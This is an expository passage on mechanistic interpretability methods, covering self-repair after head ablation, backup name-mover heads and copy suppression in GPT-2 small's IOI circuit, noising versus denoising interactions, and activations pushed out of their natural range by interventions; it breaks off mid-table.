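Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The remaining 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's original behaviour erasure and its response to the ablation anti-erasure. This response occurs only if the neuron's subtraction depends on the head's output. If an earlier component drove both the head and the neuron, the neuron would still subtract 0.7 after the ablation, and the logit would fall by 1.

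Researchers looked for neurons that compensate for an ablated attention head in the last MLP layer of four models. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of cases. After they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most on a given token had usually been lowering the correct logit and now lowered it less. Picking the neuron whose effect on the logit rises most favours neurons whose effect started low, so this probably overstates how much of the layer's response comes from neurons lowering the logit less. About 40% of the neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

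This repair would be hard to block by ablating a fixed list of neurons. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most for head 10.11.

Attention heads can also erase. McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a word from earlier in the text when the model is already predicting that word, which they call copy suppression. In IOI, head 10.7 is one of the two negative name-mover heads. The name-mover heads write "Mary" into the stream, and head 10.7 then lowers the logit of "Mary". Ablating the name-mover heads leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, so the logit of "Mary" falls by less than it otherwise would.

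### Attention that moves to another token

The softmax inside a head can also hide the effect of an ablation, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing either the first or the second token's score before the softmax shifts all the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both scores shifts the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

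Edin and colleagues counted an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. They chose the thresholds for a case to get a countable set of examples, so the numbers show that the effect is common but don't measure how often it occurs.

If the ablated head helped later heads to find one token, their attention may move to another token that holds the same information. The ablated head's own attention can't shift in this way when a hook overwrites the head's output before the projection, because the hook acts after the softmax.

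### Backup heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the clearest account of what each head contributes after the three name-mover heads are ablated. On its IOI prompts, zeroing those three heads lowered GPT-2 small's average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The table shows the direct contributions of all 144 heads to the logit difference. MLPs and other terms supply the small remainder.

| | Intact | Name-mover heads ablated | Change |
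|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-mover heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

By Rushing and Nanda's definition, the self-repair is −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of what the name-mover heads contributed. The eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues listed account for only about half of this. The other half comes from heads outside that list, whose combined contribution had been against the correct name. These heads include the two negative name-mover heads, so reduced copy suppression is probably part of the reason.

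The study's method looks for heads whose importance grows when a researcher removes a known set of heads, the primary set $P$. It tests each candidate head $u$ twice, once with $P$ in place and once with $P$ ablated. With $z$ for the logits and a subscript for what is ablated, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_P - z_{P \cup u}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\text{intact}} - z_u\big)$$

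Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{mean over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$. In words, it is the variance of the changes, weighted by probability. It ignores a shift that is the same for every token, and for small changes it is about twice the KL divergence. Scoring all 141 candidates takes 283 runs of the prompt set besides the intact one, and the researcher doesn't need to know the right answers.

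The subtraction is needed because a backup head can look irrelevant in the intact model. Suppose that the answer gets a contribution of 1 if the primary head is present, whatever the backup does, and that the backup supplies the 1 if the primary head is absent:

| Ablated | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup head | 1 |
| Irrelevant head | 1 |
| Primary head | 1 |
| Primary and irrelevant heads | 1 |
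| Primary and backup heads | 0 |

With the primary head in place, ablating the backup head changes nothing, just like ablating the irrelevant head. Slightly changing the backup's output changes nothing either, so its gradient is also zero. The researchers prove that no score based on a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish the backup from the irrelevant head. The growth score can, because it is positive for the backup and zero for the irrelevant head.

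For the real backup heads, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. With zero ablation, the growth score reached an AUC of 0.941, far above single ablation, while the best gradient method on the intact model reached only 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name-mover heads gave 0.758, because that ranking also picks up heads that were important all along. Still, only four of the eight backup heads were among the top eight by growth score.

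To check that this wasn't a response to general damage, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-mover heads in damage to IOI, change in output probabilities and depth. With these sets as $P$, the AUC averaged about 0.40 on new prompts, which is below chance, so the backup heads respond to the loss of the name-mover heads in particular.

The growth score had a built-in advantage in reaching its AUC of 0.941, because Wang and colleagues had found the backup heads by ablating the name-mover heads. The researchers therefore built a second list of dormant heads from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the correct name and can copy names but contribute little directly. Three of the five heads on this list were also on the original one. On the second list, the growth score reached an AUC of 0.983, while single ablation reached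 0.444.

That second list also shows that someone who knows what to look for can find the backup heads in the intact model. Without any ablation, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96 on the original eight, and ranking them by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name-mover heads gave 0.93. The proof covers neither ranking, because the first uses knowledge of the task and the second compares heads with each other. Conditional co-ablation is most useful when a researcher doesn't yet know what the primary heads do.

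### The freezing test

A head whose contribution grows after an ablation may not affect the answer. To test this, the researchers ablated the name-mover heads and held selected heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that those heads couldn't respond. Any further fall in the logit difference, compared with ablating the name-mover heads alone, measures how much the selected heads' response had offset the ablation.

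| Heads held at their intact outputs | Further fall in logit difference | Backup heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top 8 by growth score | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top 8 by effect after removal only | 0.03 | 1 |
| 8 random heads | 0.27 (± 0.37) | 0.25 on average |
| Top 8 by activity matching the name-mover heads' | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top 8 by the best gradient method | 1.36 | 0 |

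The backup heads account for part of the compensation. Their direct contribution had risen by 1.11, but freezing them to prevent that rise produced a fall of only 0.57, so other components must have compensated for the freezing. Freezing the heads chosen by either of two other rankings caused a larger fall than freezing the top eight by growth score, and one of those sets included none of the listed backup heads. A large fall is therefore not enough to identify a backup head, and the eight listed heads are clearly not the only ones involved.

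The method works much better on the IOI backups than in general. The researchers repeated the test on 12 combinations of removed heads and prompts, covering name-mover, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads. The growth score agreed with the results of freezing in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the top heads by growth score to a set of induction heads completed the circuit better than adding random heads, but adding each model's own next induction heads did at least as well in three of them.

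### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to reuse the intact run's normalization in the ablated run. In TransformerLens, with `remove_head` as defined for that library, the code is

```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)

def keep_scale(scale, hook):
    return cache[hook.name]

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt,
    fwd_hooks=[
        ("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", remove_head),
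        ("ln_final.hook_scale", keep_scale),
    ],
)
```

Applying `keep_scale` without `remove_head` should reproduce the intact logits. The code freezes only the final normalization, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the scale in every layer. Freezing every layer raised the AUC for the backup heads from 0.941 to 0.983. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, and the average growth of the other heads fell below zero, so normalization had been adding noise to the ranking. However, freezing the scale gives later layers vectors of a length they would never normally get. If the ablation shortens the stream by 5%, dividing by the old scale leaves the normalized vector 5% too short.

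Freezing every later component as well leaves only the direct effect. Comparing three runs then shows where the repair comes from. In this example, the head's direct effect is 0.5:

| What may respond to the ablation | Change in the correct logit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.50 |
| The final normalization | −0.31 |
| The final normalization and all later components | −0.10 |

Normalization compensates for 0.19 and the later components for 0.21. Freezing the heads and MLPs separately would divide the later components' share between them, though the two parts may not sum to 0.21. With everything frozen, the experiment cannot detect a head that works through later components, such as the previous-token head. The frozen components also keep the outputs they produced when the ablated head was present, a combination that the model would not produce on its own.

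A third remedy is to ablate a head together with its backups. Ablating the three name-mover heads and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Joint ablation requires knowing which heads to include. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Removing more heads also causes more general damage, so a joint ablation needs damage-matched controls.

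Edin and colleagues use an example from Judea Pearl to explain when a joint ablation is appropriate. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes each look innocent. Stopping both would save him, which shows that together they caused the death, but it doesn't predict what would happen if only one refused to fire. Similarly, someone who plans to delete a single head from a model needs to know its total effect, including any compensation by later parts of the model.

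The most thorough way to deal with normalization is to remove it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the changing scale in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalization layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. They compared each head's direct effect when the final scale is fixed with its effect when the model recomputes that scale. In the original GPT-2 small, the two differed on average by 49% of the average effect. In the modified model, the difference was zero.

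The models without normalization are slightly worse at predicting text. On a filtered part of the Pile, GPT-2 small's loss rose from 2.79 to 2.88. They are also overconfident, partly because certain neurons in the last MLP layer, which had regulated confidence through the normalization, no longer have any effect. Fine-tuning was unstable and sometimes failed. A result from such a model is evidence about the original only if the component under study has survived the fine-tuning. Removing normalization also does not prevent repair through erasing neurons, copy suppression or backup heads.

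### Artifact or part of the mechanism

Rushing and Nanda found that normalization can compensate for an ablation without any learned response. This made them more cautious about their initial assumption that models learn to repair themselves, and they suggest that other instances of self-repair may also be side effects of putting a model into states that never occurred in training. A trained model never loses a head in normal use, so it is unclear why training would produce backups for one. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, which would favor models that can compensate.

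Rushing and Nanda prefer another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer treats the residual stream as a provisional answer and updates it to reduce the remaining error. Any head that can copy names may therefore copy one if no earlier head has done so. Backup heads also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, and in IOI they start copying if they receive the residual stream that the name-mover heads normally read. Some heads contribute less when a researcher adds their own output to their input, which is also consistent with the hypothesis. Later components don't seem to compensate for ablated previous-token and induction heads, though Rushing and Nanda describe that evidence as anecdotal.

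Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation isn't a reaction to damage at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then set those neurons to a series of values. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the neuron's own value, $\lambda = -1$ is its value on the paired statement with the opposite answer, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. A later component's contribution followed a straight line:

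$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they supported the answer more as the main neurons supported it less. Lines fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted most of the variation at the two points halfway between. A component that switched on only after serious damage would instead have stayed flat and then risen. In IOI, seven of the ten testable heads also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

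In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup heads' output grows gradually as the name-mover heads are weakened. Scaling the name-mover heads' output down by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% increased the size of the backup heads' output by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% respectively, with no threshold at which the backups switched on. The paper describes the backup heads as dormant until the name-mover heads fail, which fits these measurements less well.

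A straight line doesn't show what a component was doing in the intact run. A component with own = 0.3 and $\gamma$ = −0.3 follows the law perfectly, yet it is dormant in the intact run and contributes 0.3 at $\lambda = 0$. Ahmad and colleagues' description of compensation as releasing an existing opposition is right for components that lowered the answer's score in the intact run, as erasing neurons do. It is wrong for the IOI backup heads, which were already contributing 0.57 in favour of the correct name. The evidence for a line also comes mainly from one true-or-false task and covers only values between those of the two paired prompts.

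Zeroing a neuron can push its value far outside that range. If the value is 11 on a true statement and 9 on its false partner, the midpoint is 10 and zero corresponds to $\lambda = -10$, which is ten times as far from the midpoint as the value on the false statement. Compensation at that point is weak evidence of how the model behaves on ordinary prompts.

Scaling a head's output down in small steps, instead of removing it at once, helps to show whether a later component's response is part of how the intact model works or an artifact of the ablation. The first small reductions resemble the variation between ordinary prompts, so if later components respond to them, the response is part of how the intact model works. If the response appears only when the head's output is close to zero, or only with one kind of replacement, it is more likely an artifact. By this test, the backup heads and copy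 suppression look like part of the mechanism, while much of the normalization effect under zeroing looks like an artifact.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether an answer should be attributed to the component that produced it in the intact run or to the components that would have replaced that component. An ablation study can avoid choosing by reporting the direct effect, the total effect and the difference. For the name-mover heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, these are 2.52, 0.28 and 2.24.

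## Why a component's measured effect depends on the rest of the model

Self-repair can make an important head look unimportant, because other components compensate when it is ablated. Ablation can also overstate a head's importance. If two heads' outputs are useful only in combination, ablating either head removes the whole benefit, so each seems to account for all of it.

### Noising and denoising in two toy models

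Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run, so it measures what a component contributes when everything else is in its clean state. Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run, so it measures what the component contributes when everything else is corrupted.

Let $M$ be the component's output and $B$ its bypass, which is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. In the toy models below, $M$ and $B$ are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The last three columns give the model's score when either $M$ or $B$ is enough (OR), when both are needed (AND), and when the two are added.

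| Run | $M$ | $B$ | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Noising effect** (clean − noised) | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Denoising effect** (denoised − corrupted) | | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under OR, noising has no effect because the bypass still produces the score, while denoising restores the score completely. Under AND, noising removes the score completely and denoising has no effect. A researcher who ran only one experiment would call the component irrelevant in one toy model and decisive in the other, although $M$ and $B$ have the same values in both. The two experiments agree only when the contributions are additive.

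*How to use and interpret activation patching* gives a more realistic AND case, a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are present there. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the effects of the head and the embeddings. Restoring a behavior by denoising a late component therefore doesn't show that earlier components are unimportant.

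### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact relation between the two experiments. With $Y$ for the model's score in each run,

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

and rearranging the terms gives

$$\underbrace{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}_{\text{pure indirect effect}} + \text{INT}$$

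The interaction, INT, is −1 for the OR model, 1 for the AND model and 0 for the sum. A negative value means the component matters less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a positive value means it matters more.

The term "pure indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of prompt and the intermediate variable is the component. The pure indirect effect includes everything later layers do with the component's output, so it is not the opposite of the direct effect on the logits described in earlier sections.

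Calculating INT requires a real second prompt. Zeroing a head's output or replacing it with its average doesn't correspond to any corrupted run, so two of the four scores don't exist. The noising effect still depends on the rest of the model, but the researcher can't divide it this way.

### Distance and curvature

Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the component and its bypass between the two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

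$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream, taken over the region between the four runs. The matrix describes how curved the rest of the computation is. If later layers were affine (a linear map plus a constant), it would be zero, and noising and denoising would agree however much the prompts differed. In transformers, the products of queries and keys, the MLPs' nonlinear functions and the normalization all add curvature.

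The simplest curved function is a product. If the score is $M \times B$, and $M$ and $B$ change by $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$, the interaction is exactly $\delta_M \times \delta_B$. If both changes shrink from 1 to 0.1, the interaction shrinks from 1 to 0.01, a tenth of either change. Prompts that produce similar activations therefore tend to produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction's size grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

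They then ranked all the heads in each model by noising and by denoising, and compared the two rankings:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gendered wording | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
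| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15" and should choose a later year. The low correlations in larger models are the most worrying, because researchers usually run only the noising experiment on those models and have no hand-built circuit to check the results against.

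Closely matched prompts make the rankings agree, but they can also hide part of the circuit. Swapping the names still leaves a repeated name in the same place in both IOI prompts, so heads that detect the repetition presumably produce much the same output on both. With this swap, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. With three unrelated names instead, induction head 5.5 ranks second out of 144.

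Some test models contain almost no interactions. Among 129 transformers compiled with Tracr, 99 had interactions below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. A circuit-finding method can therefore do well on these models without having to handle the interactions that make real transformers difficult.

### Six heads in the IOI circuit

The effects below are averages over 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a prompt containing three unrelated names. The unit is the logit difference.

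| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | Backup name-mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but in the clean run the interaction cancels nearly nine tenths of it (2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294), and the head ranks only twelfth. Noising head 9.6 even improves the model's score, so a researcher who saw only that result might conclude that one of the three main name-mover heads makes the correct answer less likely.

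Denoising misranks different heads. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or help to detect it. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising, in nineteenth place. This is largely because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Even if head 5.5 supplies its clean signal, the name-mover heads have neither name to copy, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can hardly change, whatever head 5.5 normally does. Its interaction of 1.062 therefore reflects the choice of corrupted prompt as well as the structure of the model.

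The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect itself. The confidence intervals are narrow only because there are 1,000 pairs, so the table does not reliably predict a head's effect on any single sentence.

### Ablating groups

When a researcher ablates two components together, they can interact with each other as well as with the rest of the model. Let $\Delta_A$ be the drop in the score from ablating $A$. The cross-interaction is the damage from ablating both components minus the sum of the separate damages:

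$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

Measuring the cross-interaction requires no corrupted prompt, so it also works with zero and mean ablation. Its sign is the reverse of INT's. In the OR model, ablating $M$ or $B$ alone does no damage and ablating both causes a damage of 1, so the cross-interaction is 1. In the AND model, ablating either or both causes a damage of 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

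The early MLPs in GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit behave partly like an OR gate. Mean-ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374, and mean-ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects, so each MLP has a larger effect when the other is already ablated.

Larger groups can produce stranger results. On the IOI prompts, replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from the corrupted prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating more of the model did less damage, and this happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit cost 1.44 when ablated alone, so the cross-interaction accounts for the difference:

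$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 = 3.67$$

which matches 3.68 apart from rounding. With the circuit intact, ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit already ablated, ablating them raises it by 1.08. The same heads help the model in one condition and push it towards the wrong name in the other.

The last token is the same in both prompts, and only attention heads bring it information from other tokens, so replacing every head's output reproduces the corrupted run at that token. The corrupted prompt contains neither name, so the model should have no preference between them on average. The 3.68 drop in logit difference is therefore the loss of the whole preference for "Mary". Ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 1.07 more, so the model now prefers "John". This is probably because "John" occurs twice in the prompt and the remaining heads still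 respond to it, without the circuit's S-inhibition heads to counteract them.

The usual test of a circuit, ablating everything outside it, wouldn't reveal this reversal. It yields only the figure of 1.44, which looks like a modest contribution from some heads that the circuit leaves out. Measuring heads one at a time wouldn't reveal it either, because the full formula for a group also includes a term for every subset of two or more members. The 26 circuit heads have 67,108,837 such subsets.

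Different relationships between heads can produce a cross-interaction of the same sign. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects repetition or helps to detect it, which fits a chain in which the S-inhibition heads rely on the other heads' output. It is positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name-mover head. These two groups do opposite jobs, so the positive values don't indicate redundancy, as they normally would. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halves the harm that head 10.7 does, changing its effect from −1.25 to −0.62. This counts as an increase because the effect becomes less negative.

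### Do the backup heads respond?

Wang and colleagues described four of the eight backup heads in the IOI circuit as behaving like name-mover heads. If these four are backups, each should become more important when the name-mover heads are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effects of ablating three of them, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, barely changed (by less than 0.02). *Conditional Co-Ablation*, however, reports that the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

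Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing three heads with eight. Across all eight heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures give an average ablation effect of 0.06 with the name-mover heads in place and 0.19 without them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the same average rises from 0.046 to 0.102. Both studies therefore find that the group becomes more important. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, more than half of the increase comes from head 11.2, which goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Another quarter comes from head 10.2, and about 1% comes from the three unresponsive heads.

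The studies also emphasize different effects. The direct contribution leaves out the response of later components, which may cancel some of the increase. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the direct contribution tripled while the average ablation effect only a little more than doubled. The paper's growth score doesn't show whether a head becomes more helpful or more harmful, because it squares the changes in the logits.

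The replacement values may matter too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* zeroed the name-mover heads, so they wrote no name to the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt about other people, so the heads wrote a different name, such as "Alice". If a backup head copies a name only when no earlier head has done so, it might respond to the zeros but not to "Alice". Heads 10.2 and 11.2 responded strongly to the same replacement, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it could explain why particular other heads didn't respond strongly.

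An experiment could settle the question by using both zeroing and counterfactual replacement on the same prompts and reporting the direct contribution and the ablation effect separately for each of the eight heads. Until then, "the backup heads take over" fairly describes the group but not every head on the list.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between noising and denoising to classify the connections in a circuit. They call a component and the connections that feed it a gate. In their toy model, two attention heads each output 1, or 0 if ablated, and an MLP applies a function to the sum $x$. With ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

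| Gate | MLP's function | Both heads | One head | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER (second head outputs 1.5) | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising finds every connection in an AND or ADDER gate, while denoising finds every connection in an OR or ADDER gate. The result of noising an OR gate depends on the search method. A method that tests each connection with all the others in place finds neither, because removing only one has no effect. A greedy search deletes the first connection it tests, since this does no harm, but then can't delete the other. The search order therefore determines which of the two equivalent connections it keeps.

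Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small using both noising and denoising. They labelled connections AND if they appeared only under noising, OR if they appeared only under denoising, and ADDER if they appeared under both. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. These results were as expected from the labels.

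In the IOI circuit, AND gates mostly join heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needs input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. Combining the two searches produced circuits whose removal did more damage, which suggests that they included alternatives that noising alone missed. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than circuits from noising alone. Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

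The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections appear only under noising and are labeled AND. The researchers therefore kept equal numbers of connections from the two searches, which reduces the problem without removing it. The three gate types also can't describe everything in the circuit. Head 10.7 lowers the correct name's logit, but by less when the rest of the model is in its clean state. Its interaction is therefore positive, as an AND gate's would be, even though it isn't one of two components that have to work together.

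### Reporting interactions or separating them

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. A large interaction is a sign that the result depends on the prompts and that a ranking of single heads may miss part of the mechanism. They point to epidemiology, where interactions are findings in their own right. In one study, alcohol seemed to promote infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and prevent it in older ones, so a single average effect would have misdescribed both groups. The extra computation for a transformer is modest. Noising each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per prompt pair, including the clean and corrupted runs, and denoising each head as well brings the total to 290.

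A measure that separates a component's own contribution from its interactions would still be useful. If someone compares head 9.9 before and after further training, a change in its noising effect could come entirely from other heads. Anyone choosing a set of heads to delete also needs individual effects that sum to the effect of deleting the whole set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description of a component would have to control for interactions, but the only methods guaranteed to do so search through combinations of components, which is impractical in large models. The alternatives that need less computation are incomplete, because direct effects miss heads that work through other heads and denoising effects depend on the corrupted prompt.

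The interaction score INT can also be zero when strong interactions cancel. Suppose the model's score is $\max(A,B) + A \times C$, and all three components are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising $A$ lowers the score from 2 to 1, and denoising it raises the score from 0 to 1. These effects are equal, so INT is 0, even though $A$ is redundant with $B$ and works jointly with $C$.

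*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with three numbers, based on how much a component improves the prediction when added to each possible combination of the other components, including none. The component's unique contribution is its smallest gain. Its redundancy is its gain alone minus its smallest gain, and its synergy is its largest gain minus its gain alone. In the example, $A$ adds 1 alone, 0 with only $B$, 2 with only $C$ and 1 with both, so its unique contribution is 0 and its redundancy and synergy are both 1.

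Aghilar and colleagues applied this method to ten heads in the IOI circuit, which have 1,024 possible combinations, and separated redundant backup heads from pairs that work together. Head 9.6 had a negative unique contribution, meaning that it made the prediction worse in at least one context. One weakness of the method is that the smallest and largest gains can each come from a single peculiar combination that the model would never produce. The number of combinations also doubles with each added component, so a researcher studying all 144 heads could only sample them.

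The interaction between two groups of components can be measured with three ablations, one of each group alone and one of both together. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) did this for selected attention heads and selected MLP neurons in several medical language models. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 (about 24%) smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that the heads and neurons overlap in function. In the other models, the interaction had a magnitude of at most 0.36, and the study does not interpret those values because they have not been replicated. It bases its conclusion on the raw difference instead of the percentage, since dividing by the sum of the separate effects gives unstable results when that sum is small.

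## When an intervention works through a pathway the model does not normally use

Ablating or replacing an activation can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Later layers still process that state, and may use neurons that are inactive on ordinary prompts. The model's answer can then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

### How an edited activation leaves the natural range

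Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a circle to explain how easily this happens. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius $r$ around a centre. One natural activation lies at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and another at $(0, r)$. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

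$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41\,r$$

This point lies outside the circle. Each number is ordinary on its own, but no input produces them together. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape without this problem is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where the range of each number doesn't depend on the others.

If natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle, copying numbers between them gives a point at most √2 times the radius from the centre. Zeroing has no such limit. If the circle has radius 1 and its centre is at (3, 3), zeroing the first number of the activation at the centre moves it to (0, 3), three radii away.

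The problem also occurs in real models. Grant and colleagues tested three methods on Llama-family models: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find directions along which copying values from another prompt changes the answer as intended. With all three methods, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because the effect of a difference depends on how later layers process it.

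### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some differences between natural activations and those produced by an intervention have no effect on later computation. If the next layer depends only on the sum of two numbers, changing (2, 2) to (5, −1) does not change its output, even if (5, −1) never occurs naturally. Such changes lie in the null space of the layer's weight matrix, the set of directions that the matrix maps to zero. A later computation may also depend only on a number's sign, in which case replacing 5 with 2 has no effect, even in a context where 2 never occurs.

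Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a computation that natural inputs leave inactive. In their example, a layer of three neurons feeds a score, and the input belongs to class A if the score is above zero. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each B activation:

| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
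| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
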